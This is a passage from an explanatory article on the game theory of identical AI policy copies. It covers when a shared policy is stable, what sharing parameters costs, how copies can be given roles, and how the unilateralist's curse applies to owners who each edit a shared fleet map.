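which is negative as long as *t*₁ is below *L*/(*L* + *G*). A large joint gain makes the safe range smaller but cannot eliminate it. If *L* is also zero, however, the change is *t*₁*t*₂*G*, which is positive however small the departures are.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with a game for two players, each with three actions, where ε is a small bonus:

| | ***a*** | ***b*** | ***c*** |
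|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ***b*** | 1 | −10 | 1 + ε |
| ***c*** | 1 | 1 + ε | −10 |

The best shared policy is always to choose *a*. If both copies choose *b* with probability *x* and *c* with probability *y*, the payoff changes by 2ε*xy* − 11(*x*² + *y*²), which is negative because copies with the same policy will sometimes clash. If only one owner switches their copy from *a* to *b* or *c*, the payoff is still 1. But if one owner moves a probability *t* from *a* to *b* and the other moves *t* from *a* to *c*, the payoff rises by ε*t*². The best shared policy is therefore unstable, even though it is deterministic. Such changes are risky, though, because the payoff falls by 11*t*² if both owners move *t* to *b*.

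Breaking the tie restores stability, but the stability may be weak. Suppose *a* paired with *b* or *c* earned 0.99 instead of 1, and the bonus were 0.1. Small joint changes would then lower the payoff, but the two owners would gain if each moved more than a sixth of the probability to its new action.

Exact ties are probably common in long tasks, where each "action" in the table is a complete plan. Two plans earn exactly the same if they differ only in how they handle a situation that never arises. For example, if no taxi in the fleet ever flashes its headlights, an owner can change how a taxi responds to another taxi's flashing headlights without affecting earnings. If two owners can each make a change like this, the equilibrium is degenerate. The theorem then no longer rules out that a joint change could help, though it may not.

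### Why a mixed policy is unstable

For a mixed policy, the proof constructs a small joint change that raises the payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, any one copy can switch to any action in its mix without affecting the expected payoff. In some games, two or three copies can switch together, in any combination, without affecting it either. But if the equilibrium is not degenerate, some larger group can change the expected payoff by switching together.

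The smallest such group has *k* members. When all but one of them switch to suitable actions, the payoff stays the same. The actions in the last member's mix now earn different amounts, but their average is still the original payoff, so at least one of them earns more. The last member switches to its best response. If each member switches only with probability *t*, all *k* switch with probability *t*ᵏ. Any incomplete set of switches leaves the payoff unchanged, so the expected gain is *t*ᵏ times the gain from the full switch.

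In the taxi game, the group has two members, Auto and Mobile. If Auto switches with probability *t* to always driving home, and Mobile switches with the same probability to always driving to work, the fleet gains 0.5*t*².

Larger groups can make the instability very weak. Suppose four taxis earn 1 if an odd number of them drive home and 0 otherwise. The best shared policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 0.5 on average. As long as one taxi still tosses its coin, odd and even numbers are equally likely, so three or fewer owners cannot change the expected payoff. All four together can raise it to 1, but if each owner shifts their taxi's policy only a tenth of the way from the coin toss to a fixed destination, the gain is at most 0.00005. This fleet is unstable by the theorem's definition, yet its owners might never discover that they could do better.

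### Ten robots with a stable policy and a better alternative

A deterministic policy can have the opposite problem, where small joint changes do harm but a large one would help. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose action *a*, *b* or *c*. If all ten choose *a*, the team earns 1. If exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, it earns 1 + ε. Any other combination earns nothing.

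A shared policy can reach the higher payoff only by randomising. If each robot chooses *b* with probability *x* and *c* otherwise, exactly one robot chooses *b* with probability 10*x*(1 − *x*)⁹. This probability is highest when *x* is 1/10, where it is about 0.39. So the best shared policy is for every robot to choose *a*, unless the bonus ε is greater than about 1.58.

That policy is stable. A single robot that leaves *a* cuts the payoff from 1 to 0, so there are no ties and the theorem applies. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, and the ten owners agree which robot will choose *b*. If each owner moves a probability *t* from *a* to the agreed action, the team earns

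(1 − *t*)¹⁰ + 1.1*t*¹⁰.

At *t* = 0.01, the payoff drops to about 0.90, and at *t* = 0.5 it is about 0.002. It exceeds 1 again only when each owner has moved more than 99% of the way, and it reaches 1.1 only when all ten have changed completely. Changing one robot at a time is no easier, because after the first change the team earns nothing until all ten have changed.

The number of owners who make changes can matter as much as the size of their changes. In the 2021 workshop paper, Emmons and colleagues describe a game with three players who each choose 0 or 1. The payoff is 0 if nobody chooses 1, −1 if one player does, 1 if two do, and −1 if all three do. The best shared policy is always to choose 0, and it is stable. Two owners can raise the payoff to 1 by both switching to 1, but if they shift by equal amounts, they gain only once each chooses 1 with a probability above two-thirds. If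 the third owner also switches, the payoff falls to −1.

As these examples show, stability gives a developer only limited reassurance, because the theorem covers only small changes and many real changes are large. An owner who replaces "always drive home" with "always drive to work" moves all of the probability at once. In a long task, reversing a single fixed choice replaces one complete plan with another, so the new plan's probability also goes from 0 to 1.

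Retraining can change many of a policy's choices even when it barely adjusts the network. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examined DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari video games. In a typical training run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of game states. An owner who lightly fine-tunes a finished policy may change fewer choices, and many of those changes may hardly affect the score. Still, a developer cannot assume that a small parameter update is a small change in the theorem's sense.

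### How often the best shared policy is unstable

Emmons and colleagues also used the small games from their search tests to estimate how often the best shared policy is mixed. They drew 100 games of each type at each of 16 settings, covering every combination of two to five players and two to five actions per player. The games came from GAMUT, a collection of game generators that Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues introduced in *Run the GAMUT* for testing game-theoretic algorithms.

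In the random games, each payoff was a random number between −100 and 100. Payoffs depended only on how many players chose each action, so the players were interchangeable. In the coordination games, the payoff was between 0 and 100 if all players chose the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise.

Emmons and colleagues made 20 attempts to find the best shared strategy for each game, each from a random starting point. Ten attempts used a standard optimisation method, as a developer might. The other ten used *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology in which actions that earn more than average become more common. The researchers took the best of the 20 results as the symmetric optimum because finding the true optimum is NP-hard.

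That optimum was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on the setting, with an average of about 47% across the 16 settings. In a further test on these unstable games, slight differences between players' payoffs caused losses when the players made changes simultaneously. None of the coordination games could have a mixed optimum, because the generator gives every mismatch a negative payoff. The best shared policy is therefore always to choose the action with the highest matching payoff, and no joint change, however large, can improve on it.

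For the smallest random games, we can check the figure by hand. With two players and two actions, there are only three payoffs, one for both choosing the first action, one for both choosing the second, and one for splitting. The best shared policy is mixed exactly when splitting earns the most, as it does for the taxis. Since the three payoffs are independent draws from the same range, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the best shared policy should be mixed in one third of these games. Emmons and colleagues found 36 in 100, well within the range of chance.

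In the larger random games, players with a stable policy could often earn more under a different arrangement, as the ten robots could. With five players and five actions, there are 126 different payoffs, and all players act alike in only five of them. The highest payoff is therefore one of those five in about 4% of games. The best shared policy was mixed in 47% of games at this setting. That leaves about 49% in which the best shared policy is deterministic and stable against small changes, but the players could earn more through large, coordinated changes that have them take different actions.

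### What random payoff tables can and cannot show

In the experiment, mixed optima turned up about half the time when payoffs followed no pattern beyond the players being interchangeable. Every game in the sample was very small, so the instability does not depend on a large fleet or a complicated task.

But we can't infer from the percentages how many deployed fleets are unstable. The one-in-three rate for the smallest games comes from counting cells in a table and would be the same for any continuous range of payoffs. In practice, the rate depends on what the copies are for. Taxis and delivery robots often do better by spreading out, whereas cars choosing which side of the road to drive on must match. The rate falls from about 47% in the random games to zero in the coordination games, where the generator always rewards matching.

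Real payoffs also have patterns that random ones lack. Sending a taxi to one street usually earns about as much as sending it to the next, but neighbouring cells in a random table are unrelated. Exact ties can make even a deterministic policy unstable. They have zero probability in GAMUT's random draws but are easy to find in tasks where the payoff counts completed jobs. The players in these tables also observe nothing, while most real copies can respond to different surroundings.

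Researchers who test algorithms on games have run into similar problems. Nudelman and colleagues found surprisingly large differences in how well the same algorithms performed on different sets of games. *GUARD* (2025), which presents a way to build more realistic test games, warns that random games are often easier to solve than real ones because their equilibria use very few of the available actions. A developer who wants to know whether a particular fleet is stable would learn more from its own payoffs, starting with whether the copies earn more by splitting up or by acting alike.

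## Robots that could take different roles: what a shared policy gives up

Two taxis that share a policy earn 1.5 on average, a quarter less than two taxis with separate jobs. That gap is the most their owners could gain by making the copies differ. In other tasks, the gap can be tiny or almost the whole payoff.

### Two robots that want one resource

The two household robots compete for one resource, which is worth 6 if the robot that gets it has a high need and 4 if its need is low. Suppose both robots are cautious when their need is low and aggressive with probability *p* when it is high. There are three cases:

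- Both needs are low (probability 1/4). Both robots are cautious and the team gets 4.
- One need is high and the other low (probability 1/2). If the robot with the high need is aggressive, the team gets 6. Otherwise chance decides and the team gets 5 on average. The expected value is 5 + *p*.
- Both needs are high (probability 1/4). The team gets 6 unless both robots are aggressive and destroy the resource, so the expected value is 6(1 − *p*²).

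Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives

*V*(*p*) = 5 + *p*/2 − 3*p*²/2.

This is highest at *p* = 1/6, where the team earns 121/24, or about 5.04. Emmons and colleagues find the same probability but make an arithmetic error and give the team's value as 77/18, about 4.28. When both robots are cautious, the resource is worth 5 on average if one need is high and 6 if both are, but their sum uses 4 in both places. The maximum also can't be 4.28, because two robots that are always cautious earn 5.

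The corrected figure shows that this team loses very little by sharing a policy. Suppose instead that one robot has priority, so it is aggressive whenever its need is high, and the other is always cautious. The team then earns 4, 5, 6 and 6 across the four equally likely combinations of needs, an average of 5.25. That is 0.21, or about 4%, more than it earns with a shared policy. The misprinted figure would make the gain 0.97. The robots lose slightly more, 0.25, from not knowing each other's needs, since with that knowledge they could earn 5.5.

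Owners who try to gain the extra 0.21 without agreeing on who has priority could easily lose more than that. If one owner makes their robot aggressive whenever its need is high, the team still earns 5.04, and it reaches 5.25 only when the other owner makes the second robot always cautious. If both owners claim priority, the robots destroy the resource whenever both needs are high, and the average drops to 4, a loss exactly five times the possible gain. Changing both robots at once therefore makes sense only if the owners are more than five times as likely to choose complementary roles as to both claim priority.

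### Four butlers and a looser symmetry requirement

The four robot butlers lose more by sharing a policy. Suppose every butler holds drink with probability *p*. A group of guests, which can reach three of the four butlers, finds no drink with probability (1 − *p*)³ and scores 0, or finds nothing but drink with probability *p*³ and scores 1. Otherwise it scores 2, so its expected score is

2 − 2(1 − *p*)³ − *p*³.

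At the best value of *p*, 2 − √2, the four groups earn about 6.63 in total. They would earn 8 if one opposite pair of butlers always held food and the other always held drink. Using one policy for all four butlers therefore gives up about 17% of that total.

Under the single policy, two owners can gain by changing their butlers together. If one fixes their butler on food and the other on drink, while the remaining two butlers keep randomising, the total rises to 7.31. If both choose food, it falls to 5.66. A developer who requires only opposite butlers to match can install the arrangement that scores 8, the highest total possible in the game. No group of owners, of any size, could then improve the result with any change, so they have no incentive to modify their butlers even though the developer hasn't restricted what they can do.

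The square arrangement does not matter. Each group misses only one butler, so the developer could have any two hold food, whether neighbours or opposites, as long as the other two hold drink. Emmons and colleagues present the game as having rotational symmetry but not total symmetry, yet any two butlers can swap places without changing the total. Each butler still needs some way to tell which pair it belongs to.

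### Agents that must split exactly in half

Kuba and colleagues give an example in which a shared policy loses almost all of the reward. An even number of agents, *n*, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise.

If each agent chooses 0 with probability θ, each of the two winning patterns has probability θ^(*n*/2) · (1 − θ)^(*n*/2). The team therefore succeeds with probability

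2[θ(1 − θ)]^(*n*/2).

The product θ(1 − θ) has a maximum of 1/4, at θ = 1/2, so the best shared policy is for each agent to flip a fair coin. This succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ. For two agents this is 1/2, as in the taxi game with payoffs of 0 and 1. It is 1/8 for four agents and 1/512 for ten. If the developer tells each agent which half it belongs to, the team always succeeds.

Much of this loss comes from the rule about which agents must be in which half. If any even split counted, ten agents tossing coins would succeed about 25% of the time, and 96 agents would succeed about 8% of the time. Most fleets are closer to the version where any even split counts. A taxi company, for example, cares how many cars go to each place and rarely cares which ones.

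In the strict version, owners could make progress and hardly notice it. Suppose the owners of ten agents commit their copies, one after another, to the correct sides of one winning pattern. The first commitment doesn't change the chance of success, as the theorem on unilateral changes implies, and each later one doubles it. After five commitments the team succeeds only once in 32 attempts, and after nine it succeeds half the time. If one owner commits to the wrong side of the agreed pattern, the team never succeeds.

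Kuba and colleagues also tested whether sharing parameters hurts training. They compared a learning method that gives each agent its own parameters with a version in which the agents share them, on two simulated-robot tasks, one with two agents and one with six. The shared version learned worse policies, and the difference was larger with six agents. But each agent in these tasks controls part of a robot's body, such as a leg or an arm. The parts may need different movements because they are built differently, so the result is weaker evidence about identical robots.

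### Which tasks reward different roles

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* provides a more general test, using agents that divide their effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and another combines the scores into a team reward. The *heterogeneity gain* is the difference between the best reward when agents can divide their effort differently and the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

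Whether different roles help depends mostly on how a task's score changes when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. If concentrating the effort raises the score, and a higher score on any task raises the team's reward, the team does better with different roles, unless the best shared plan already puts everyone's whole effort into a single task. If spreading the effort evenly is always at least as good, different roles bring no gain.

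When each item needs only one robot, foraging robots can collect one item each by choosing different items. If they all choose the same item, they collect only that one. Military commanders dividing troops among several battlefields gain nothing by choosing differently if only the total on each battlefield counts. Two commanders who each send half their troops to a battlefield do as well there as one who sends a full force.

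The paper then compares agents that share one neural network with agents that each have their own, in several simulations. The largest gains came when the best agent on each task set that task's score and the worst-covered task set the team's reward:

- In a navigation task with two agents and two goals, separate networks raised the reward by 0.21. The agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals and covered neither properly.
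- In a game of tag, two chasers earned a reward only when they had caught both of their targets. Separate networks raised it by 3.47. With a shared network, both chasers concentrated on one target.
- In a football drill, one agent had to deal with the ball and the other with an opponent. Separate networks raised the reward by 1.76.

Each simulation has its own reward scale, so the three gains cannot be compared. The controls are more informative. In the football drill, the theory predicted that two reward rules would not favour different roles, and the gains under those rules were 0.01 and −0.08, both within the noise.

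The theoretical gains overstate what a shared policy must give up, because they are measured against a team whose members all make the same fixed choice. Copies of one policy can also choose at random. Suppose four agents each choose one of four tasks, and the reward is the fraction of tasks that at least one agent chooses. They earn 0.25 if they all choose the same task and 1 if they all choose different ones, a gain of 0.75. If each chooses at random, they cover about 68% of the tasks on average, and the gain from taking different roles falls to 0.32. The trained agents in the paper also showed a gain of 0.75, so those with a shared network must all have picked the same task.

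Randomising helps much less when the team earns a reward only if it covers every task. Four agents choosing at random cover all four tasks about 9% of the time, so the gain from letting them differ is still 0.91 out of a possible 1. Owners therefore have far more to gain from making their copies differ when every role must be filled than when an overlap reduces the reward only a little.

### One policy that takes an identifier as input

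A developer can also assign roles by giving each robot an identifier, like the index numbers that let one network steer several simulated vehicles. For example, one network could send odd-numbered taxis home and even-numbered taxis to work. In principle, a large enough network can represent any set of roles.

Training often fails to find those roles, however. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared separate networks, a shared network and a shared network with identifiers in two simple games. One game rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. The agents play ten rounds and can see what everyone did before. The average rewards over ten training runs, where 1 is the best possible, were:

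| Agents | Different actions: separate | Different actions: shared | Different actions: shared with identifier | Same action: separate | Same action: shared | Same action: shared with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

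Adding identifiers to the shared policy helped when the agents needed to take different actions, but with 16 agents the score was still only 0.13, compared with 0.64 for separate networks. Identifiers also made the agents worse at choosing the same action, which they did every time when they shared a policy without identifiers.

Tessera and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting updates. Two agents may observe nearly the same thing but need to act differently. Because they share weights, an update that teaches one agent its role can push the other away from its own. When the researchers gave the agents only their identifiers as input, the conflict almost disappeared and the agents scored higher, even in small teams. Most robots need to see their surroundings, so removing observations is not a general solution.

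One remedy is a *hypernetwork*, a second network that takes an agent's identifier and produces the weights for that agent's policy. All agents still learn through one shared set of parameters, but the part of each update that depends on identity is separate from the part that depends on observations. In 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, the method was competitive with six others. In Dispersion, a task in which four agents need different roles, it performed as well as separate networks, while an ordinary shared network with identifiers performed poorly. If an owner sees poor results from an identifier, the cause may therefore be a training problem that the developer could fix rather than a limit on what a shared policy can do.

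### Why developers still share parameters

Agents with separate networks each have to learn every skill on their own, and they can do badly when the best behaviour is the same for all of them. In the table above, 16 agents with separate networks scored only 0.07 when they had to match. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* reports a similar result in a game where eight agents earned a reward only if they all chose the same task. Separate networks scored 0.75 less than a shared one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best possible reward is the same for both, and the gap shrank towards zero with longer training. An owner who retrains one copy from scratch would have the same problem and much less data than the whole fleet can supply.

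Other evidence suggests that sharing helps early in training and specialisation helps later. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes training a language model, Qwen3-8B, for two jobs, searching for information and writing an answer. The training adjusted small sets of weights added to the model. One set shared by both jobs did slightly better at first, but separate sets overtook it, and their lead kept growing. These jobs differ more than two taxi routes do, so the result is better evidence about specialised roles than about copies that only need to avoid each other.

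Some of the disadvantages of sharing a policy also come from how developers implement it. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) calls a single policy for all roles the predominant approach in teams of language models. But a shared policy can learn some roles slowly if others dominate its updates. In an experiment from *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), a standard shared policy needed 281 training steps to achieve 90% of a given improvement. After the researchers changed how much each role counted in the updates, a shared policy needed only 136.

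Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) say in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that developers usually prefer identical strategies mainly because they require less computation. In their experiments with simulated teams, agents that behaved differently from one another were better at finding solutions when rewards were rare, and they kept skills that helped them through repeated disruptions. A comparison in a stable environment could miss this second advantage. Owners might therefore value having copies that differ for reasons that don't show up in the fleet's average earnings.

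### Roles among robots that have not met before

A fixed identifier helps only if the robots that work together have different ones. Suppose a large fleet has equal numbers of odd and even taxis, and chance decides which two serve the same pair of groups. About half the time, both taxis are odd or both are even, and they go to the same place. The fleet therefore earns 1.5 on average, the same as it would earn by tossing coins.

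Fixed roles can even do worse than a shared plan. If a developer gives half of the household robots permanent priority and pairs form at random, a quarter of the pairs contain two robots with priority and earn 4. Another quarter contain none and earn 5. The remaining half contain one of each and earn 5.25. The average is about 4.88, below the 5.04 that the robots could earn with one shared plan. A rule such as "the robot with the lower serial number has priority" avoids this, but it requires each robot to know the other's number.

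Robots can sometimes work out their roles by watching each other. In the navigation task with two goals, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensing range of agents with a shared network increased.

Robots that see exactly the same situation still need something to tell them apart. Patil and colleagues have each agent draw a random number at every step and broadcast it to the others. The numbers rank the agents, and each agent's network leaves out information about those ranked below it. The highest-ranked agent chooses based only on the tasks, while lower-ranked agents can also take into account those ranked above them. This lets the agents coordinate without permanent identifiers.

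In tests on simulated movement tasks, a policy trained with four agents also worked for teams of two to eight. The method was less flexible in a game where each agent had to choose a different action from a set of three. Agents trained in threes always succeeded, but those trained in pairs failed when a third joined. A developer using this method would need to train for the team sizes that owners will use.

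## Users who judge a change by their own noisy evidence

In the games so far, every owner knew what each combination of actions would earn. Real owners often have to estimate this from a little experience. Suppose all the taxis in a fleet navigate by one shared map, and the owners are considering adding a shortcut that may save every taxi time or leave them all stuck in traffic outside a school. Each owner has tried the shortcut on a few different days and formed an opinion. They all want it on the map only if it helps the fleet, but any one of them can add it without the others' agreement.

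Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the danger in such situations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each person acts on their own judgement, someone will make the change more often than is good for the group, even if nobody is selfish and nobody's estimates are biased, because the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one to start a plague. Their other examples involve scientists, journalists and governments, so the taxi example applies their model to a case they don't discuss.

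### How the risk grows with the number of users

Let *V* be the true value of the change, which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Each of *N* users sees *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and makes the change if the total is above zero. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is at most *x*. One user then holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), and the probability that at least one user acts is

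1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change is harmful, with *V* = −1. A single user approves it only if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four users, the chance that at least one approves it is 49.9%. If 96 owners can each edit the map, a change with *V* = −2 will go ahead 89% of the time, although each owner has only a 2% chance of approving it.

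Errors in judgment rarely block a helpful change. If *V* is +1, four users will miss the change only if all four badly underestimate it, which happens less than once in a thousand times. The highest estimate determines whether anyone makes the change, and errors don't cancel out in it as they do in the average.

The risk grows with the number of owners because their errors are independent. If every owner relied on the same faulty traffic data, they would all make the same mistake, and the risk would stay at 16% however many owners there were.

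The problem is reversed when any one user can block a change. Suppose a new way of merging into traffic works only if every taxi uses it. The most pessimistic owner then decides whether the change goes ahead, and with four owners, that owner blocks a change worth +1 half the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

Owners can usually undo a bad edit to a map, which makes the problem milder. But the harm may go unnoticed for a while, and owners who disagree may waste effort reversing each other's edits.

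### What the other users' inaction reveals

A more careful user would require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for the case where *V* comes from a standard normal distribution, so that helpful and harmful changes are equally likely beforehand. A sole user should make any change with a positive estimate. With two users, each should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above about 1.

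A user whose estimate is exactly 0.54 has no reason to prefer either making the change or leaving it alone. On average, half of that estimate is noise, so taken alone it suggests a true value of 0.27. But the user's decision matters only if the other user has not already made the change, which means the other user's estimate is below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers the expected value to zero. With four users, an estimate of 1 suggests a value of 0.5 by itself, but the expected value again falls to zero once the user considers that the other three have not made the change.

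Bidders at an auction should reason in a similar way. The winner is usually whoever overestimated the item most, so a sensible bidder offers only what they would think the item was worth if they learned that everyone else had valued it less.

In the earlier example, with four users, the higher bar lowers the chance that a change worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. A change worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

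No user acting alone can improve on this rule. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that in these situations, with finitely many possible observations, any local symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium. McLennan's theorem already covered the global optimum, and Emmons and colleagues proved the local result for common-payoff games in general ten years after Armstrong. Armstrong's shorter proof relies on the payoff being linear in any one user's probabilities, so a change that helps when one user makes it also helps when all the users share a small enough version of it equally.

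### When each user has only a yes or a no

The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the same reply to the curse with simpler evidence. It accepts the mathematics of Bostrom and colleagues but points out that their central result concerns people who ignore what others' inaction implies. The argument adapts a jury model from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998).

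Suppose a shortcut is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one raises the fleet's payoff by 1 and a bad one lowers it by 1. Each of 15 owners gets a favourable or unfavourable signal that is correct 75% of the time.

Suppose first that every owner adds the shortcut whenever their signal is favourable. The choice of an owner with a favourable signal then matters only if nobody else adds it, which means the other 14 all had unfavourable signals. With one favourable signal and 14 unfavourable ones, the odds are about 1.6 million to one against the shortcut, so the owner should leave it off the map.

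But if every other owner reasons the same way and never acts, their inaction no longer reveals anything about their signals. For an owner with a favourable signal, the chance that the shortcut is good is then 75% again, so that owner should add it. So neither rule is an equilibrium when everyone follows it.

What does work as a shared rule is to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. Let *r* be the probability of doing so. If the shortcut is good, each of the others stays inactive with probability 1 − 0.75*r*, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − 0.25*r*. An owner with a favourable signal is willing to randomise only if, given that the other 14 have done nothing, the shortcut is equally likely to be good or bad:

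0.75(1 − 0.75*r*)¹⁴ = 0.25(1 − 0.25*r*)¹⁴.

Dividing both sides by 0.25(1 − 0.75*r*)¹⁴ and taking the fourteenth root gives

(1 − 0.25*r*)/(1 − 0.75*r*) = 3^(1/14) ≈ 1.082,

so *r* is about 0.145. Each owner with a favourable signal should add the shortcut only about 15% of the time.

In a note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) mention the same case and say that the probability of acting on a favourable signal should fall as the number of people rises. It starts to fall only at three, since two owners should both still act on every favourable signal.

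The solution is much better than acting on every favourable signal, but it still leaves a lot of error. The table compares it with two alternatives, on a scale where perfect knowledge would earn an average of 0.5:

| How the 15 owners decide | Bad shortcut goes on the map | Good shortcut stays off | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All act on every favourable signal | 99% | under 0.1% | 0.01 |
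| All act on 14.5% of favourable signals | 43% | 18% | 0.20 |
| One owner decides for everyone | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 0.48 |

Adding owners doesn't help those who randomise. As their number grows, the two error rates in the second row level off at about 42% and 19%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found similarly that when a jury must be unanimous to convict, a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. A fleet likewise keeps its old map only if every owner leaves it alone, so missing a good shortcut corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

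Majority voting does better because it uses all 15 signals. An owner who acts alone knows only their own signal and can learn about the others only from the fact that nobody has acted. This is weak evidence when owners ignore most of their favourable signals anyway. A vote counts every signal equally, so it goes wrong only when at least 8 of the 15 are wrong, which rarely happens.

Since the shared rule is mixed, owners can also gain by changing it in different ways, as the two taxis can by driving to different places. The average payoff rises from 0.198 to 0.204 if one owner starts acting on every favourable signal and another stops acting altogether, but it falls to 0.167 if both start acting on every favourable signal. Agreeing that one particular owner will decide raises it to 0.25, even though this ignores 14 of the 15 signals. Armstrong also thought it plausible that people could do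 better by taking different roles.

This advantage depends on the evidence being crude. When users have detailed estimates, as in Bostrom and colleagues' model, a shared threshold does somewhat better than letting one person decide, because users can act on strong evidence and ignore weak evidence without tossing a coin.

### A sensible rule that is worth changing

This assumes that users have already found the best shared rule, but a developer may well install a worse one. For example, each taxi might test shortcuts itself and add any that looks good to the shared map. This rule is the best possible one for a company with one taxi, so a developer who trained the policy on one taxi at a time would have no reason to doubt it.

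With three taxis and signals that are 75% accurate, the rule earns an average of about 0.20. An owner who stops their own taxi from adding shortcuts raises that to 0.25. This doesn't contradict the theorem on unilateral changes, because the installed rule is not a local symmetric optimum. All three taxis would do better if each ignored about 30% of its favourable signals. A single user can therefore have good reason to change their copy when the installed rule is plausible but not optimal, as happened when the two taxis' training stopped early.

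Each owner still needs to know what the others are doing. If a second owner also stops their taxi from adding shortcuts, the average stays at 0.25, because one taxi adding shortcuts does as well as two. If all three owners do this, the fleet never adds a shortcut, and the average drops to zero.

### Why owners may not vote according to their own evidence

*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that the sincere voting in Condorcet's theorem need not be a Nash equilibrium, even when all the voters want the same thing, so voters may still need to think strategically.

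*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about pandemic restrictions whose numbers also fit a lenient test of shortcuts. Suppose good and bad shortcuts are equally common, and a good one passes an owner's test 90% of the time while a bad one passes 60% of the time. If 15 owners decide by majority vote, one owner's vote matters only when the other 14 split evenly. If those 14 vote according to their tests, an even split means that seven of them saw the shortcut fail. That would be very unusual for a good shortcut, so even if it passed the last owner's test, the odds are about 640 to 1 that it is bad, and that owner should vote against it.

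A simple majority is too low a threshold for such a lenient test. If all 15 owners vote according to their tests, a bad shortcut wins 79% of the time. Requiring 12 votes out of 15 cuts this to 9%, while good shortcuts still win 94% of the time. The higher threshold also makes honest voting an equilibrium. An owner's vote now matters only if exactly 11 of the others are in favour, and in that case the shortcut is probably good if it passed the owner's test and probably bad if it failed.

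The earlier majority vote doesn't have this problem because its signals were 75% accurate in both directions. If the other 14 owners split evenly, their signals cancel out, so the last owner should follow their own signal.

The right number of votes is hard to set if the company doesn't know how lenient the owners' tests are. Han and colleagues propose holding a poll first. Everyone reports their own evidence, sees the totals, and then votes for whichever option now looks better. They prove that with many voters, this comes close to an equilibrium in which no group can gain by voting differently together. The poll also suits identical copies, because in a large class of cases an ordinary majority vote has no equilibrium in which everyone with the same preferences follows the same deterministic rule. Copies would have to randomise or differ from one another. In tests with skewed evidence,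 AI agents running on a reasoning model reached the right decision more often with a poll than without one.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) gives general conditions under which jurors do best by voting sincerely if they can communicate or if their disagreement can end in a mistrial. In *Sincere voting in large elections*, Acharya and Meirowitz (2017) reversed Austen-Smith and Banks's finding by adding voters who receive no information favouring either option.

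According to *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), when voters have aligned preferences, a majority vote almost surely finds the better option if and only if no group of voters could gain by changing their votes together. Owners who have found a good way to vote therefore have little to gain by forming a bloc.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the *principle of conformity*, a general rule for people who are trying to serve the common good and could each act alone. Under this rule, each person becomes less willing to act, or to block others, by just enough that the group no longer does either too often. The paper describes three ways to follow it.

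People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If five users average estimates that each have a standard normal error, they go ahead with a change worth −1 only about 1% of the time. If each acts alone, at least one of them makes the change 58% of the time. But discussion takes time, and people may not know who else could act. Sometimes sharing the information is the risky act, as when scientists disagree about publishing a dangerous discovery. People who have heard all the same evidence may still disagree.

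Users who can't talk to each other can adjust their own judgement, as in the calculations above. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do this well. The adjustment requires estimating how many others could act and how reliable their evidence is, and the value of a real decision is seldom a single number. A developer could avoid part of this difficulty by doing the calculation once and building the threshold into every copy, but the threshold would be wrong for a fleet of a different size.

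The third way is for users to keep their own opinions but defer to the group in how they act, as in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of the five users may decide, the chance that a change worth −1 goes ahead drops from 58% to 16%. A majority vote reduces it to 3%. People can also follow existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone, or create new ones, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. If no vote is possible, each person can try to predict the result of one and act only if they expect a majority in favour. This works less well when people overestimate how many others agree with them.

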